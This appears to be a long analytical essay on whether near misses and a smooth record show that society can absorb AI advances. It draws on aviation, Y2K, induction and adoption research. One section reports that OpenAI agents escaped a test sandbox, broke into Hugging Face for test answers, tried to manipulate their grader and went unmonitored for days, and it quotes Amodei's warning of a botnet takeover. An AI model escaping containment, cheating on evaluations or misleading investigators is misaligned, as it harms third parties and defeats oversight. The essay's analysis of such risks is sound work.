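People can see the same near miss as a disaster that *did not occur* or as one that *almost happened*. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who saw a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took fewer precautions. Seeing a disaster that almost happened cancelled this effect and encouraged more precautions. The researchers tested the pattern among people with varying expertise, in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

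Suppose a storm leaves a house untouched but drops a tree on the empty car outside. The owner can truthfully tell neighbours that the house came through another storm, or that anyone sitting in the car would have died. Dillon calls the first a "resilient" near miss and the second a "vulnerable" one, though the labels describe how people see the event, not how strong the house is. She thinks the difference mainly affects how bad people imagine the consequences would be, and has less effect on how likely they think the event is.

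Describing every quiet outcome as a disaster that almost happened would also be a mistake, because it would make people spend too much on threats that were never serious. The experiments show that wording changes behaviour, but we need facts about the event to judge which wording is right.

### How airlines learn from near misses

Organisations can correct for some of this. Commercial aviation provides good evidence because airlines collect so much data. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines became safer after accidents, including other airlines' accidents. Airlines learned from a near miss only if it belonged to a category that the industry already recognised and that people knew had caused accidents before (Georgetown University, *U.S. Airlines Learning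 from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*).

The second condition excludes dangers that have not yet killed anyone. In March 2000 Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 came in too steeply and too fast at Burbank, California, ran off the end of a short runway, broke through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots had made such approaches there before without an accident. Researchers call this "normalization of deviance": a risky practice comes to seem normal because nothing bad has followed. The space shuttle *Columbia* is a deadlier example. Insulating foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 earlier missions for which NASA had usable images, and NASA came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in *Columbia*'s wing, and seven astronauts died.

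Even good data on near misses may not show whether an airport was resilient or lucky. In one month of surveillance at four American airports, no two aircraft collided on the ground, but some came within about three seconds of colliding. Atlanta had the most of these near misses, with 21. Memphis had only 5, but its rate was higher, at about 30 per 100,000 encounters between aircraft compared with 8 at Atlanta. A high rate may mean that an airport is dangerous, or that its controllers are unusually skilled at moving aircraft close together. Madsen and colleagues raised this question about Atlanta. A count of near misses can't answer it, because investigators would also need to know what kept the aircraft apart each time and whether it would work again.

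Leadership seems to matter as well. Madsen also studied faults on uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. Design World reported that NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the project's importance.

AI companies were familiar with escapes from test environments before the summer of 2026, but no escape had yet caused a serious accident. The airline evidence suggests that organisations learn least from near misses of this kind. An OpenAI employee told Booth (2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*) that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company, which tried to patch the hole each time.

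### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and had loosened some of the usual safeguards to do so. Agents running on the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers to the test. Hugging Face went to the police without knowing who the intruder was. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

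According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but that the company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models. Nobody was hurt, and people have drawn opposite lessons from the incident.

One reading is that the safeguards worked where they mattered most, because the damage was small and OpenAI stopped the agents. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that the models were pursuing a task people had given them, had set no goals of their own, and could not prevent OpenAI from shutting them down. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argued in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented the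 whole incident. Her view is harsh on OpenAI but fairly reassuring about the technology, because it implies that the remedy is already known.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the other reading of the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He accepted that the economic damage was minimal, but warned that this made the incident easy to dismiss. In his view, a group of agents that was just as misaligned (as ready to pursue ends its developers did not intend) but more capable could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Because of the incident, and because AI had begun to speed up its own development, he asked companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up.

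Amodei, who runs a rival of OpenAI, wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

His forecast still assumes that misalignment will stay fixed while capability grows and that defenders will improve little in the meantime, which critics can reasonably question. If companies train the next models to cheat less, or defenders use the same advances to protect their systems, the larger disaster need not follow. The first six months of his forecast end in March 2027, so events have not yet tested it.

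### What stopped the agents

How far the outcome shows resilience or luck depends on what kept the damage small. Several safeguards might have done so. The isolated environment failed, and monitoring did little better. OpenAI did not by default monitor models undergoing evaluation, Booth reported, and it did not notice the attack for several days, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Hugging Face did detect the attack and defend itself, but it had to use Chinese models because restrictions on the leading American ones made them unsuitable. OpenAI was also able to shut the agents down.

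So the last resort and the victim's own defences held, but the barriers meant to prevent an attack did not. The choice of target also mattered. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that OpenAI was lucky the agents had hit another AI company and not ordinary people. Booth made the same point about hospitals and power grids. The agents were trying to do well in a test, and Hugging Face could lose the answers without much harm to anyone. The damage was limited because the agents happened to be after something fairly harmless, and nobody had designed that as a safeguard.

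Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR, who helped to investigate, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that after the agents found the answers, they kept working together to try to understand and manipulate the system that would score them. She called relying on securing test environments a "losing battle" when agents may be much more capable six months later.

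The optimistic reading would be much more convincing if investigators reran the same models in similar settings and found that they avoided targets where people would get hurt, or if Hugging Face's defences proved able to stop a much stronger attack. It would be less convincing if the models attacked a simulated hospital just as readily, or if the shutdown had worked only because the agents never tried to resist it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access that METR thinks outsiders would need for such work, including the models themselves, complete transcripts and interviews with staff.

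The investigation in August fell well short of that. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents. They relied on AI, including an agent that had taken part in the attack, to read this material, and could not rule out that the AI had misled them. They focused on one week in July, although OpenAI had seen agents break out of test environments as early as May.

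Events since July are also informative. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated the break-in as a security problem, and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. By November it was monitoring all internal uses of models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI learned from a near miss, which counts in favour of adaptability. But an agent escaped a training sandbox in September, two months after the warning. A record of companies catching most such attempts early, while their models get stronger, would be far better evidence of resilience than the small damage at Hugging Face.

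Outsiders may never see that record. Booth reported that California and New York require large AI companies to disclose safety incidents only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI disclosed the break-in by choice. A threshold that high could exclude many near misses that other companies might learn from, and lead the public to underestimate how often they happen.

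*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) falls between these two readings and welcomes the incident as a lesson that did little harm. It compares the break-in with the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that got out of hand in 1988 and infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm led to the first emergency response team for computer security. The paper argues that a complex technology will have accidents whatever its managers do, and that society should learn what it can from the mild ones. The comparison suggests that people are willing to learn from accidents, but the international network that grew from that first team took until about 2005 to build.

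Judging by what is public so far, the break-in was more a near miss than a disaster that safeguards prevented. It also gives reason to doubt that the quiet years before it show resilience. Amodei wrote that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious cyberattacks. If he is right, *L* was low in those years, and society's defences against such attacks had hardly been tested.

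### The year-2000 bug

A quiet outcome can also mislead people into thinking a warning was false. The usual example is the year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K. To save storage, programmers had long written years with two digits, so many systems would read 00 as 1900. In the late 1990s people feared power cuts, grounded aircraft and lost bank records. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion on checks and repairs. Very little seemed to go wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that consultants had invented the threat.

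Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, argues that repairs were the main reason Y2K caused so little disruption. When a Swedish nuclear operator tested its reactor's computers by setting them forward to 1 January 2000, the computers shut the reactor down. Chrysler ran the same kind of test at a car plant in 1997, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. But the repairs missed some errors. A laboratory system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated mothers' ages from January 2000, so more than 150 pregnant women received wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

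The economist John Quiggin, the most persistent sceptic, argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. His best evidence is that schools, small businesses and whole countries that did little came through about as well as those that did a lot. These countries included Italy and Russia, which governments had advised people not to visit around the date change. He also notes that many date errors should have appeared during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in 2000, but no serious incidents occurred. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that he and a few others predicted a non-event on this basis, so hindsight bias can't explain his view.

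The calm in countries that started late also puzzled people who had done the work. A banker who had helped coordinate the repairs said the question was "plaguing all of us", according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a press report reproduced by the Cult Education Institute. The usual answer, given in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, is that software companies sent their corrections to customers everywhere, so those who had not prepared benefited from those who had. Thomas adds that better repair tools cut the cost of fixing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents, which let latecomers catch up.

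If this answer is right, the unprepared countries were never a fair comparison group. Some of them had also prepared more than their reputation suggests. Thomas cites one set of estimates in which Italy spent $97 per telephone line in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States. Dividing by telephone lines roughly adjusts for how much each country relied on computers.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Thomas concedes that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat, partly to sell equipment. Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed fixing, but objects to the advice that everyone else should check everything, even microwave ovens. For most systems, he would have waited and repaired whatever broke. Kraft's experience gives each of them some support. The food company tested 832 industrial controllers and found date problems in about three, which suggests that most of the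 checking was unnecessary. But Kraft regarded every controller as critical to safety or quality, and it could not have known which ones were faulty without testing them all.

The research firm IDC estimated that the world had overspent on Y2K by about $70 billion, Computerworld reported. That would be less than a quarter of the total, which was at least $300 billion, whereas Quiggin thought most of the money was wasted. Both numbers are uncertain, and Quiggin says that nobody ever carried out a serious evaluation. Thomas led Y2K services for a large consultancy, and Quiggin had publicly committed himself to the opposite view, so both had reasons to interpret the quiet outcome as they did.

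Y2K is therefore not a simple example of a false alarm. If the repairs prevented serious failures, it shows that society can adapt, but only because people believed the warning and paid for the work. In that case, Y2K is a poor reason to ignore the next warning, because people would have to make a similar effort again.

Y2K was also unusually easy to prepare for. Australia's Treasury observed beforehand that firms knew exactly when the problem would arrive and so had time to make other arrangements, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. Engineers could find many of the faults by setting a clock forward. AI's dangers have no known date, and engineers can't reveal them by changing a clock. The nearest substitute is to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and OpenAI was doing this when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

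## What can a run of smooth cases prove about a larger jump?

Y2K was a single event, but people who argue from past absorption usually have several smooth cases in mind, which should count for more than one. In 2008 the computer security specialist Dan Geer described how the public responded to warnings of a "digital Pearl Harbor", a devastating attack on computer networks. As Geer (2015) recalls, people typically replied that "if it was all that likely it would have happened by now", and that every day without such an attack made it less likely ever to come.

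That reply is an *induction*, an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Each smooth case is some evidence that the next will be smooth too. But three or four cases may be weak evidence, and they may be evidence only about cases of a similar size.

### Hume's problem and Russell's chicken

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past. Henderson reconstructs his argument in *The Problem of Induction*. Bread has always nourished people, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them. This assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure logic can't prove the assumption, because a loaf could, without contradiction, look the same and poison people. Experience can't prove it either, because every argument from experience already assumes it. Hume concluded that people make the inference out of habit.

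Bertrand Russell gave the problem its best-known illustration in *On Induction*, a 1912 chapter. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell argued that even if the future has always resembled the past, this doesn't show that it will continue to, because we have experience only of "past futures, but not of future futures".

Hume's problem can't settle the dispute over AI, because it applies equally to both sides. Anyone who warns that AI capabilities will keep growing quickly is also projecting a past pattern. Russell still thought that repeated cases make an outcome more probable, though never certain. The practical question is why some inductions are better than others. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on induction found "no rewarding general answer" to it, only partial ones.

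The chicken's mistake suggests, as a partial answer, that what a run of cases can prove depends on background knowledge as well as the number of cases. The chicken had been fed hundreds of times but had no idea why. If the man was raising it to eat, the meals and the killing had the same cause, and someone who knew this would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same meals. Russell's example of swans is similar. A person who has seen only white swans can reasonably expect the next one to be white, but should be less sure after learning that colour varies a lot in many species, even if they have seen no more swans.

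The comparison with the chicken shows that the strength of an induction depends on why the past cases turned out as they did, as well as on how many there were. It is still unfair to the optimists, because whoever fed the chicken planned to kill it, and nobody has a similar plan for society.

### The rule of succession

In 1774, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how likely another success is after a run of successes, for someone who knows nothing else. By his *rule of succession*, after *n* successes and no failures, the probability that the next case also succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After three smooth AI advances, the rule gives a 4/5, or 80%, chance that the fourth will be smooth.

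The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that every possible success rate is equally likely at the start (Zabell, 1989). All the cases must therefore have the same chance of success, and their order must not matter.

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), he took the Earth to be 5,000 years old and put the chance that the sun would fail to rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215. He added that this figure suited only someone who knew nothing about why the sun rises. In the treatise's example of how badly the rule can fail, a ten-year-old child would have an 11/12 chance of living another year, while an 80-year-old man would have a better chance, 81/82.

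Each AI system is more capable than the last, just as a person is older in each year of life. Laplace's rule of succession doesn't account for such changes. After three smooth cases, it gives an 80% chance that the next will also be smooth, whether each case was easier than the one before or came closer to a crisis.

The strong version of the argument also needs more than one further success, because it claims that society will adapt in time to every dangerous capability. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) gives the probability that, after *n* successes, the next *m* cases will all succeed as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). By this formula, the chance of four more smooth cases after the first three is 50%.

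Many people have found such answers too gloomy. Laplace's starting assumption gives a universal law no chance of being true, so no run of successes, however long, can support one. In 1847 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan called these probabilities minimums, which other knowledge could raise. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving the universal law an even chance at the start. After three smooth cases, starting with an even chance that society always copes raises the probability of four more from 50% to 90%.

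The two observers arrive at 50% and 90% only because they started with different beliefs. Haldane's even chance is a reasonable starting point for a law of arithmetic, but a generous one for the claim that society can absorb AI advances of any size.

### What a few cases can rule out

Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has gone well a few times. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded colleagues who reported no deaths or complications that such events may still happen. Their shortcut puts the highest plausible risk at 3/*n*, but it works only for more than about 30 patients. For smaller numbers, Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact bound. If each case fails with probability *p*, then *n* smooth cases in a row have probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.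 The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For three smooth cases, the upper bound on the share of advances that cause a crisis is 63%. Even if the share were that high, three advances in a row would still go smoothly about one time in 20.

| Smooth cases so far | Chance the next is smooth (Laplace) | Chance the next four are all smooth (Laplace) | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
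|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 95% |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | 63% |
| 10 | 92% | 73% | 26% |
| 59 | 98% | 94% | 5% |

The bound is a worst case, so critics of the argument from past absorption would be wrong to use it as their best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new dye for X-ray images that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. Under the 3/*n* shortcut, the risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old dye. But if doctors had good reason to expect the new dye to resemble the old one, their best estimate for the next patient would be about 0.02%.

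Optimists can use the same reasoning. If AI resembles earlier technologies, their long record should count too, and the argument no longer rests on three smooth cases alone. But the calculation assumes that resemblance, which is premise 3, so it can't also be evidence for it. With few cases, the starting assumption largely determines the answer. Winkler and colleagues found that after ten trials without a failure, different standard starting assumptions, all meant to be neutral, gave upper bounds on the failure rate from almost zero to 24%.

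### A robust society or a fragile one

To see how the evidence adds up, suppose society is either robust, and absorbs each AI advance smoothly with probability 0.95, or fragile, and does so with probability 0.70. An observer at first thinks the two equally likely. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

A robust society gets through three advances smoothly with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857. For a fragile society the figure is 0.70³, or 0.343. By Bayes' rule, the observer's confidence that society is robust should rise to

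0.857 / (0.857 + 0.343) ≈ 71%

That is a real gain on 50%, though a fragile society would also have produced this record about a third of the time.

Suppose that one of the three cases was actually a crisis that people later remembered as smooth. A robust society has exactly one crisis in three cases with probability 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or about 0.135, and a fragile one with probability 3 × 0.70² × 0.30, or 0.441. Confidence that society is robust falls to about 23%. One crisis lowers it so much because a fragile society is six times as likely to have a crisis in any given case. It would take almost six more smooth cases to offset it.

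Someone relying on memory can't tell which of these records is true. If people come to remember half of all crises as smooth, three apparently smooth cases raise confidence only to about 60%.

The forecast for the next advance changes much less, from an 88% chance of smooth absorption after three smooth cases to 76% if one of the three was a crisis, because even the fragile society absorbs most advances. People who are wrong about which society they live in can therefore still be right about the next advance. Over ten more advances, however, the robust society has a 60% chance of avoiding any crisis, while the fragile one has less than a 3% chance.

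### Separate tests or one continuing test?

All this assumes that we can count the cases, but Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show that Laplace's answer depends on what counts as one trial. Societies as a whole got through the four years since ChatGPT's release without crisis. If those four years are a single trial, the rule gives a 67% chance that the next four will also be calm. If each year is a trial, the chance is 56%, and it approaches 50% as the periods get shorter.

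Sevilla and Erdil recommend the last answer. In their formula, after *T* quiet years, the chance of *t* more quiet years is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). They caution that the formula is a poor guide when people have good reason to think the event is rare.

By this formula, the chance of a fifth quiet year is 80%. But a calendar year may be the wrong unit in a rapid takeoff. If AI research sped up tenfold, and the risk of a crisis depended on the amount of progress rather than on time, the coming year would count as ten, and the chance of it being quiet would be 29%.

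Successive releases also aren't fully independent. A few companies build them, the same schools and employers have to deal with them, and the next release can arrive before the effects of the last one appear. The shortfall in young Americans' employment was still growing in mid-2026, several generations of models after ChatGPT, so nobody could have confirmed that society had absorbed the first release smoothly before the next ones came out. If everything since 2022 is one continuing test, society has at most one smooth case, which is still unfinished.

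In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider an assessor of safety-critical software who suspects that each test result depends partly on the one before. As the tests continue without a failure, the confidence the assessor can safely claim rises and then falls, because after a very long run of successes the assessor may suspect that the tests were too easy or that failures were missed. This result depends on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so it doesn't mean that smooth AI releases should make people more afraid. But both suspicions apply to chat assistants, because many people used them only for simple tasks, and total employment figures didn't show their effect on first jobs.

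Society has had more tests than the list of AI releases suggests. Many countries held elections in 2024 under different laws and with different media, and thousands of universities and employers had to work out their own responses. The results share some causes, such as the safeguards built into a few popular assistants, but they still amount to far more than one test. They strengthen the evidence about how societies handle chat assistants, but add little about much stronger systems, because all of them involved systems of roughly the same strength.

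### Beyond the tested range

A bridge that has carried cars for ten years has not been tested with a train. If the cars weigh two tonnes each and cross one at a time, they show only that the bridge can hold two tonnes. Its limit could be five tonnes or 500, and another million cars would not help us tell which. An engineer could still work out whether a train can cross by examining the steel and the design.

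A safe record can lose much of its value as evidence when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely through autumn and winter in one city and must now drive there in spring and summer. For an assessor who is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous than the old one, and who makes cautious assumptions, 1,000 driving situations without a failure in winter count only as much as about 120 in summer. More winter driving soon stops helping, because the assessor's prior beliefs also limit how much it can show about summer.

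That is a large discount for a move to easier conditions with the same car. With AI, the system changes along with the conditions, and a larger jump will probably be harder to absorb. Someone arguing from past absorption also can't start out 90% confident that the jump will be no harder, because the argument is supposed to establish that.

The example of the robust and fragile societies has the same gap. After three smooth cases, the observer is 71% confident that society is robust, but to forecast a much larger jump, the observer also needs to know how likely each kind of society is to absorb it. If the robust society has a 90% chance and the fragile one 60%, the overall chance of absorption is 81%. If those figures are 60% and 20%, it is 49%. The observer can't learn which pair to use from a record of small advances.

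### If small steps explain the smooth record

In its 2025 account of iterative deployment, OpenAI called the steady growth in its models' usefulness "an advantage for safety" because people could get used to each improvement. If this is right, society has adapted smoothly partly because the steps were small.

A third society might absorb small advances with probability 0.95, as the robust one does, but a large jump with probability only 0.30. As long as every advance is small, a smooth case is equally likely in this society and the robust one, so it isn't evidence for either over the other. An observer who thought the two equally likely at the start should still think so after a hundred smooth cases.

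*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is a joint paper by two groups that disagree about AI's long-run effects. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote it with members of the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI radically transforming the world within a decade. The two groups agreed that AI will be a normal technology until what they call strong AGI arrives. Since both expected a fairly ordinary record up to that point, such a record does little to show which group is right about the long run.

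Small steps may not fully explain why society has adapted smoothly to AI so far. When ChatGPT was released, most people had never used anything like it, and tens of millions tried it within months. Society absorbed this sudden jump in access, which counts in the optimists' favour. But there was no comparable jump in capability, because the model behind ChatGPT was only modestly better than models that software developers could already use.

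To the extent that past AI advances were absorbed smoothly because they came in small steps, the record is good evidence for taking more small steps. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this reasoning, which Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping". A company first uses its self-driving cars in a limited way, so that little can go wrong. Safe driving then supports a cautious prediction about a limited period ahead, and the prediction improves as evidence accumulates. Success at one stage justifies moving to the next, but not skipping several stages.

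### Many small steps in a short time

Defenders of the argument can reply that a rapid takeoff need not involve a large jump. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the singularity happens bit by bit". According to *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, an unofficial summary, Google DeepMind's approach to safety also assumes that capabilities won't jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow smoothly. If each new system is only slightly better than the last, no step is larger than those society has already handled.

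This is a good reply to anyone who pictures a single overnight leap, but speed still matters. Suppose a robust society faces 20 small advances and has a 5% chance of a crisis at each. It should expect one crisis on average, and it has only a 36% chance of avoiding one altogether. If the advances are spread over 20 years, it should expect one crisis in that period, with time to recover and learn. If they all arrive in one year, it should expect a crisis that year.

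Small steps can also pile up. Fifty cars that cross a bridge one at a time never put more than two tonnes on it, but bumper to bumper they weigh as much as a locomotive. Whether small AI advances pile up depends on how long institutions need to deal with each one. According to the DeepMind summary, accelerating progress could leave very little calendar time to notice problems and react.

### What critics have to show

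Doubts about extrapolation are not evidence that the next advance will cause a crisis. A bridge that has carried only cars may still hold a train. People have claimed that "this time is different" about many technologies, and an objection that fits every new technology can't show that a particular one is dangerous. Critics who expect the next case to differ in kind need their own evidence, such as a harmful ability that earlier systems lacked and that existing defences were not built to stop.

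The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence of this sort, if Amodei is right that the models of 2023 could not have carried it out. Critics would need different evidence to show that AI will overwhelm schools or the job market.

People also disagree about who should have to prove their case. According to Fortune, Miles Brundage objected that OpenAI, in its 2025 account of its safety policy, favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. MIRI also responded to that account, arguing that OpenAI's plan relied on unproven assumptions that OpenAI was responsible for proving. Optimists can answer that no company could ever prove a new system harmless, so waiting for proof would delay its benefits indefinitely.

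A run of smooth cases can't settle whether a larger jump is safe enough, because that depends on how bad a mistake would be. An 80% chance of a smooth release may be good enough for a chat assistant that a company can withdraw within a day if it proves faulty, but it would be reckless to accept the same odds for a system whose mistakes nobody could reverse.

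## Does slow adoption give society time to adapt?

If schools, hospitals and firms take years to adopt a new AI system, even a sudden advance in what AI can do would affect society gradually. That would make premise 3 of the argument from past absorption much more plausible.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case for expecting slow adoption to give society time to adapt in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

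### Four stages and their speed limits

The essay separates four stages that people often confuse when discussing AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations and laws change in response. The table adapts an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship.

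| Stage | Example from legal work | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A company trains a new language model | Researchers need feedback from real use to know what to improve |
| Innovation | A publisher builds a legal research tool on the model | A capable model is not yet a reliable product |
| Adoption | A lawyer starts using the tool | She has to change her habits and learn where the tool goes wrong |
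| Diffusion | Most firms use it and reorganise their work | Firms, courts and regulators have to agree on new rules |

Removing one limit on adoption speeds it up only until the next limit takes effect. OpenAI can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but a lawyer still needs months to learn what she can trust it with, and her firm may need years to change how it trains junior staff and charges for their work.

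In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compared how many people use AI with how much they use it. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but their use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The essay put the resulting gain in labour productivity at less than one percentage point.

Caution slows adoption further where errors can kill. One of the essay's examples is a program that Epic, a supplier of hospital software, sold as an early warning of sepsis. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the infection. Such failures give hospitals good reason to test the next tool slowly.

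### What "normal" means

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" means neither mundane nor predictable, though many readers had taken it to mean dull. AI companions had surprised most observers, and the election manipulation that many people predicted had not arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor would not guess what AI's social effects would be in three to five years, even assuming the technology stopped improving.

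They concluded that this unpredictability makes AI a more serious challenge for institutions, which will have to react quickly to effects that nobody foresaw. They claim that the long chain from a new capability to its effects on society gives people many chances to step in, not that society will adapt by itself. They describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction.

The guide also predicts slow effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly. It explains that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should therefore change anyone's mind about the thesis. This position is consistent, but it means that only evidence about the use of AI and its consequences can test the thesis, and such evidence arrives late.

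The two have become more cautious about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In the guide's main text they wrote that the framework would survive even this, though they conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. That November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, and put measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement first on its agenda. Kapoor and Narayanan, the best-known defenders of premise 3, still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they now make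 an exception for something very close to what this report calls a rapid takeoff.

### Altman and Vinsel on inertia

Altman accepted part of this view in August 2026. He told the podcaster David Senra that he had expected much more disruption very soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and had thought software businesses would be vulnerable straight away. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* quotes him as saying, "The economy just has so much inertia." People kept doing the same things and buying from the same companies, much as they had kept going to Blockbuster after Netflix began posting DVDs. He concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", but did not say by how much.

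SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) reports that Altman had assumed organisations would reinvent their work almost as quickly as the models improved. He now recognises that they first have to change their software, compliance procedures and staff responsibilities. He welcomed the delay because it would make the transition "smoother and slower". The Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (2026) reports that in the same interview he called some built-in inertia "probably a good feature of human society".

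Altman's company earns more if people adopt AI faster, so his admission that they have been slow is fairly credible. He also offered himself as an example, saying he still sorts through his inbox by hand although he believes OpenAI's agent Codex gives him a better way to do it.

Lee Vinsel, who studies how people take up technologies, gave historians a similar account in November 2026. His *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* describes adoption as a social process in which information spreads first and learning follows. Hype encourages people to experiment, and early adopters show what is possible while everyone else watches. Most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy to explain. They trust their own experience more than advertising, so they keep a tool if it works for them and otherwise forget about it. Vinsel finds the adoption of generative AI "totally normal, and boring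 even" by this standard.

Vinsel draws on decades of sociology rather than new data, and he limits the judgement to adoption so far. His account concerns people who choose tools for themselves, or managers who choose for their staff. It explains why a historian might take five years to start using AI in an archive, but it is less useful for understanding harms that people suffer from someone else's use of AI.

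### Wide use and deep use

Critics reply that people have already adopted chat assistants faster than past limits on adoption would have allowed. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Netflix or Instagram. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the chart misleading. Netflix started with a small catalogue and charged for subscriptions, and a social network is of little use until a user's friends join. Two months of growth mostly reflects curiosity, and they noted that ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million users.

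That slowdown did not last, since ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users. Their evidence about how deeply people use AI is better. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chat assistant for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

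*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, disputes another of the essay's comparisons, between generative AI and personal computers. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years, while personal computers reached 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that generative AI may still have spread more slowly, because computers cost far more and their owners may have used them for more hours. The critique argues that smartphones, search engines and social media are fairer comparisons, and that these spread within years. It adds that a survey of adults misses AI built into companies' own software.

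The critique is probably right that the personal computer is a poor comparison for AI, because people use AI on devices they already own. That helps explain why so many people tried AI quickly, but not how soon a hospital or a court can reorganise around it. According to the critique, Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion, but slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". Whether society will adapt is a question about institutions, so this objection is less damaging than it sounds.

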